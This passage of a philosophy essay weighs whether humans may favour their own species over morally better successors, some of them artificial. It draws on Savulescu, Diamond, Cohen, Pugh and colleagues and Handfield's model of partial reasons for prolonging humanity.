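Savulescu also changes the burning building example. If we heard that the people inside were permanently unconscious, we would feel much less need to mobilise every resource to save them. He concludes that we care about persons, not about humans as such. The example shows that capacities matter, but not that they are all that matters. Grau cites the American philosopher Cora Diamond's observation that we don't eat our dead. A corpse can't think or feel, but we wouldn't eat a man who had died in an accident even if his flesh were healthy. Diamond thinks that not regarding people as food is part of having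 the idea of a human being at all. Neither she nor Grau is trying to excuse the mistreatment of animals, and Grau finds the arguments against factory farming utterly convincing.

McMahan admits that customs such as burying the dead are hard to justify if only an individual's own properties matter. He asks whether this counts against the theory or against the customs. The customs are good evidence that people value humanity in ways that go beyond valuing reason or feeling. They are weaker evidence that we are entitled to prefer humans to better successors, because burying the dead takes nothing from anybody else.

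Part of the disagreement is about what reasons are. Williams held that someone has a reason to do something only if she could come to do it by reasoning soundly from what already motivates her, including her loyalties and projects. Savulescu objects that, on this view, parents who didn't care about their children would have no reason to care about them. Grau replies that such parents might still come to care by reflecting on their other commitments. He adds that even if some reasons don't depend on what anyone cares about, a reason to care about humanity could be one of them.

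### Conserving what exists

Savulescu later looked for a more modest defence of partiality with Pugh and Kahane. Their paper, *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (2016), discusses the political philosopher G. A. Cohen, who defended a bias towards keeping valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with something better. On Cohen's view, a museum might have sufficient reason not to let a weaver unpick its medieval tapestry, even if she would make a finer one. He also thought we could value things because of their relation to us, as when a family keeps a rickety dining table because a much-loved grandfather built it.

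Cohen applied both ideas to humans, who are valuable creatures and, he added, "are us". He considered a genetic change that would eliminate envy, and said he wouldn't want to remove all our bad features, partly because they belong to the package we cherish. This is plausible for faults such as vanity or forgetfulness, but less so for cruelty. Because cruelty makes other beings suffer, we should remove it even if we are fond of our other flaws.

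Cohen accepted that a large enough gain could justify replacing what we have, though he thought we should still regret the loss. Pugh and colleagues raise the worry that his attitude may be no more than status quo bias, the habit of preferring the current state of things simply because it is current.

Pugh and colleagues think a better defence of favouring our own species would start from ordinary partiality to family and friends. If your brother and two strangers are drowning, you may save your brother instead of the strangers. But you could not justify saving one person instead of two by saying that only the one shared your race. So only some attachments justify partiality, and we need a way to tell which. The philosopher John Cottingham proposes that an attachment must have a place in most plausible plans for human flourishing. Pugh and colleagues worry that this would permit racial favouritism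 in any society where it happened to help people flourish. An alternative is to require that the relationship be valuable for its own sake.

They suggest that belonging to humanity might pass this test because only other humans have shared in the history through which we developed the abilities that separate us from other animals. They illustrate the resulting view with two fires, in each of which you can save either a human or a kind, intelligent extraterrestrial. If the human is permanently unconscious, you must save the extraterrestrial. If the human is conscious and as capable as the extraterrestrial, you may save the human.

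This partiality for our own species is very weak. Pugh and colleagues suggest that our duties to persons of every species may take priority over it. They cite McMahan's view that even if membership of our species were valuable for its own sake, it would permit us to do only "marginally more" for fellow humans. Suppose this means 5 percent more. A rescuer could then save 100 humans instead of 104 equally capable successors, but not instead of 110. By contrast, a rescuer's brother can count for more than two strangers. Pugh and colleagues also report that Cottingham and Scheffler doubt that partiality for humanity makes sense at all.

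But even a weak reason to favour our own species can be enough when no one has a competing claim. A couple who have a human child when they could have had a happier artificial one don't fail to rescue anyone. If nobody has a right to be created, slight partiality could make it reasonable for humans to go on having children, unless we have a strong duty to make future populations as happy as possible.

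### Handfield's two kinds of reason

Loyalty to humanity may also be stronger at some times than at others. In *A good exit*, the philosopher Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons for prolonging the species are partial, because they depend on the attachments and projects of the people who would otherwise be the last few generations. Following Lenman and Scheffler, he thinks the last generations lose something important when nobody continues what they began. Humans will die out eventually, so some generation has to suffer this loss. Delaying extinction spares the people who would have been last and passes the loss to others who would not otherwise have existed.

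Handfield expresses this in a simple formula:

*w*ᵢ(*n*) = *p*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ(*n*)

Here *w*ᵢ(*n*) is the well-being of generation *i* if there are *n* generations in all. The private goods *p*ᵢ are those that generation both produces and enjoys, such as food and pleasure. The shared goods *s*ᵢ(*n*) depend on what later generations do for its projects.

Suppose the present generation has private goods of 50, and would gain shared goods of 20 if it had children who continued its work. But the planet is failing, so the children's private goods would be −60, and they would have no successors to give them shared goods. The parents would gain 20 by creating people whose lives are worse than nothing. Their partial reasons favour having the children, while impartial reasons oppose it. Handfield adds that if creating such children counts as harming them, and we may not harm innocent people for our own benefit,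 humans might be morally required to die out.

He thinks this conflict is almost certain to arise if humanity lasts long enough. The Sun will swell into a red giant in about five billion years, and the Earth will be too hot for life long before that. But impartial reasons clearly favour extinction only when nearly everyone who could still be born would have a wretched life. Suffering over the next ten or twenty generations wouldn't be enough, because later ones might flourish. Humanity's present situation doesn't meet this condition, even if climate change turns out very badly.

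Handfield finds little impartial value in survival for its own sake. He compares a population the size of New York's that lasts a short time with one the size of Swindon's that lasts much longer. If the same number of people live equally good lives in both, he sees no reason to prefer the longer history. He also does not think that preserving the Uffizi's paintings for some time after the last human dies would be worth one painful kick in the shins. He accepts that Cohen's conservatism might provide some reason to delay extinction, but expects that enough future misery would outweigh it.

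However, he assumes for the sake of argument that it is better for very happy people to exist than not. If so, millions of years of happy lives seem a much stronger reason to continue than the present generation's wish to have its projects carried on. His claim that the main reasons are partial is therefore more convincing to people who doubt that we should create happy lives for their own sake.

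People can share in bad things as well as good ones. Handfield suggests that if our descendants committed vicious injustices, their disgrace might make our own lives worse. A person who has spent her life fighting cruelty could then have a partial reason to prefer gentler successors to human great-grandchildren who would undo her work.

### A guilty relative

A woman whose brother has robbed a bank may still visit him in prison, pay for his lawyer, and hope he has a long life. She may not hide the money for him or lend him a gun. She can remain loyal to him after a serious crime and make sacrifices for him, but she may not impose sacrifices on other people. Loyalty to humanity could likewise permit us to hope that humans go on, and to work for it, despite the wrongs they have done, but it wouldn't permit us to keep hens in cages so that there could be more humans.

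The requirement that an attachment be valuable suggests another limit. The members of a gang may be fiercely loyal, but if all they do together is rob people, their loyalty isn't worth much. Humanity is more like a robber's family, because humans share languages, jokes and medicine as well as wars. The human victims of their crimes also belong to humanity, so someone who renounced it because of the slave trade would renounce the slaves along with the traders. Other animals don't belong to humanity, so the way we treat them puts more strain on this loyalty.

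Few would blame a daughter for never speaking again to a father who keeps beating his wife and shows no sign of stopping. The kind of partiality that Pugh and colleagues describe is likewise permissible but not compulsory, so a person who looked at slaughterhouses and felt no attachment to her species would not be a traitor. She would still have to respect other people's rights.

### Fighting fair-minded successors

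If successors asked humans to stop having children and leave them the planet, humans would be entitled to refuse, and even slight partiality towards their own species would help explain why. If the successors then tried to kill or sterilise people who had done nothing to forfeit their rights, those people would be entitled to fight back. The attackers' good character would not change this, just as it would not stop someone from being entitled to fight off an armed intruder.

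The question is harder when the attackers are justified. Philosophers who write about war disagree about whether innocent villagers may shoot down a pilot who is justified in bombing a nearby weapons factory, although he knows the explosion will kill some of them. Many people think they may, since they have done nothing to lose their right to life and standing still to die is a great deal to ask of them. If so, the people of a human town may fight successors who have to destroy the town to prevent a far worse disaster. Stirner's remark about defending himself and not his right fits this case better than it fits the tiger.

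Partiality matters more for people outside the town. A stranger with no ties to either side should presumably let the successors prevent the disaster, while the sister of someone in the town might be allowed to help him. Other humans probably could not join in merely because the townspeople are human. A tie that justifies saving 100 humans instead of 104 successors can hardly justify killing successors who are acting rightly to prevent a much greater loss.

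Loyalty to our species justifies even less if humans are the aggressors. If human factories were poisoning the successors' children, the successors could use force to shut them down, and we would have no more right to defend the factories than a bank robber's sister has to shoot a policeman to protect him. If visitors instead wanted only to change our customs, people could refuse to have their minds altered, as patients can refuse treatment, and could resist anyone who tried to alter them by force. But killing visitors who merely argued against an old festival would be grossly disproportionate.

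### Heirs without human bodies

How much any of this counts against replacement depends on who "we" are. Handfield thinks later generations can benefit us by continuing our projects even if they aren't members of our biological species, but only if they have some cultural continuity with us. If distant, unrelated aliens happened to achieve everything we had hoped our descendants would, it would add nothing to our lives. He suggests a fuller model could weight shared goods by how closely two generations are connected.

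Suppose human descendants would provide shared goods worth 20, with a weight of 1. Artificial descendants are less closely connected to us, so the goods they provide have a weight of 0.8, but they are so much better at finishing what we started that those goods are worth 30 before weighting. The weighted value is then 24 for artificial descendants and 20 for human ones, so even our partial reasons would favour the artificial descendants.

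Two imaginary cases separate culture from biology. In the first, humans bring up artificial children on human songs and stories. In the second, machines raise human babies who know nothing of what humans ever made or thought. The accounts of partiality seem to differ on whether humans may favour each group.

| Account | What the tie depends on | Artificial children with our culture | Human children without it |
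|---|---|---|---|
| Williams | Belonging to our species | Probably not | Yes |
| Grau | The everyday idea of a human being | Perhaps | Yes |
| Pugh and colleagues | A shared biological and cultural history | In part | In part |
| Handfield | Continuing our culture and projects | Yes | No |

Most people would probably want to rescue the human babies and tell them where they came from, and they might also love the artificial children they had sung to sleep. But parents who adopt a son don't usually conclude that they could do without their daughter. If people's partiality extended to artificial children, they would have a reason to welcome them, but only someone who cared about nothing except culture would think that artificial children made further human children unnecessary.

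Morally better successors might also change the culture they inherited. Handfield thinks a generation whose practices we found hateful might not really be our cultural descendants. Some people today might feel that way about successors who closed every butcher's shop and bullring. But if they had done so after reading Singer, they would be completing a change that humans began.
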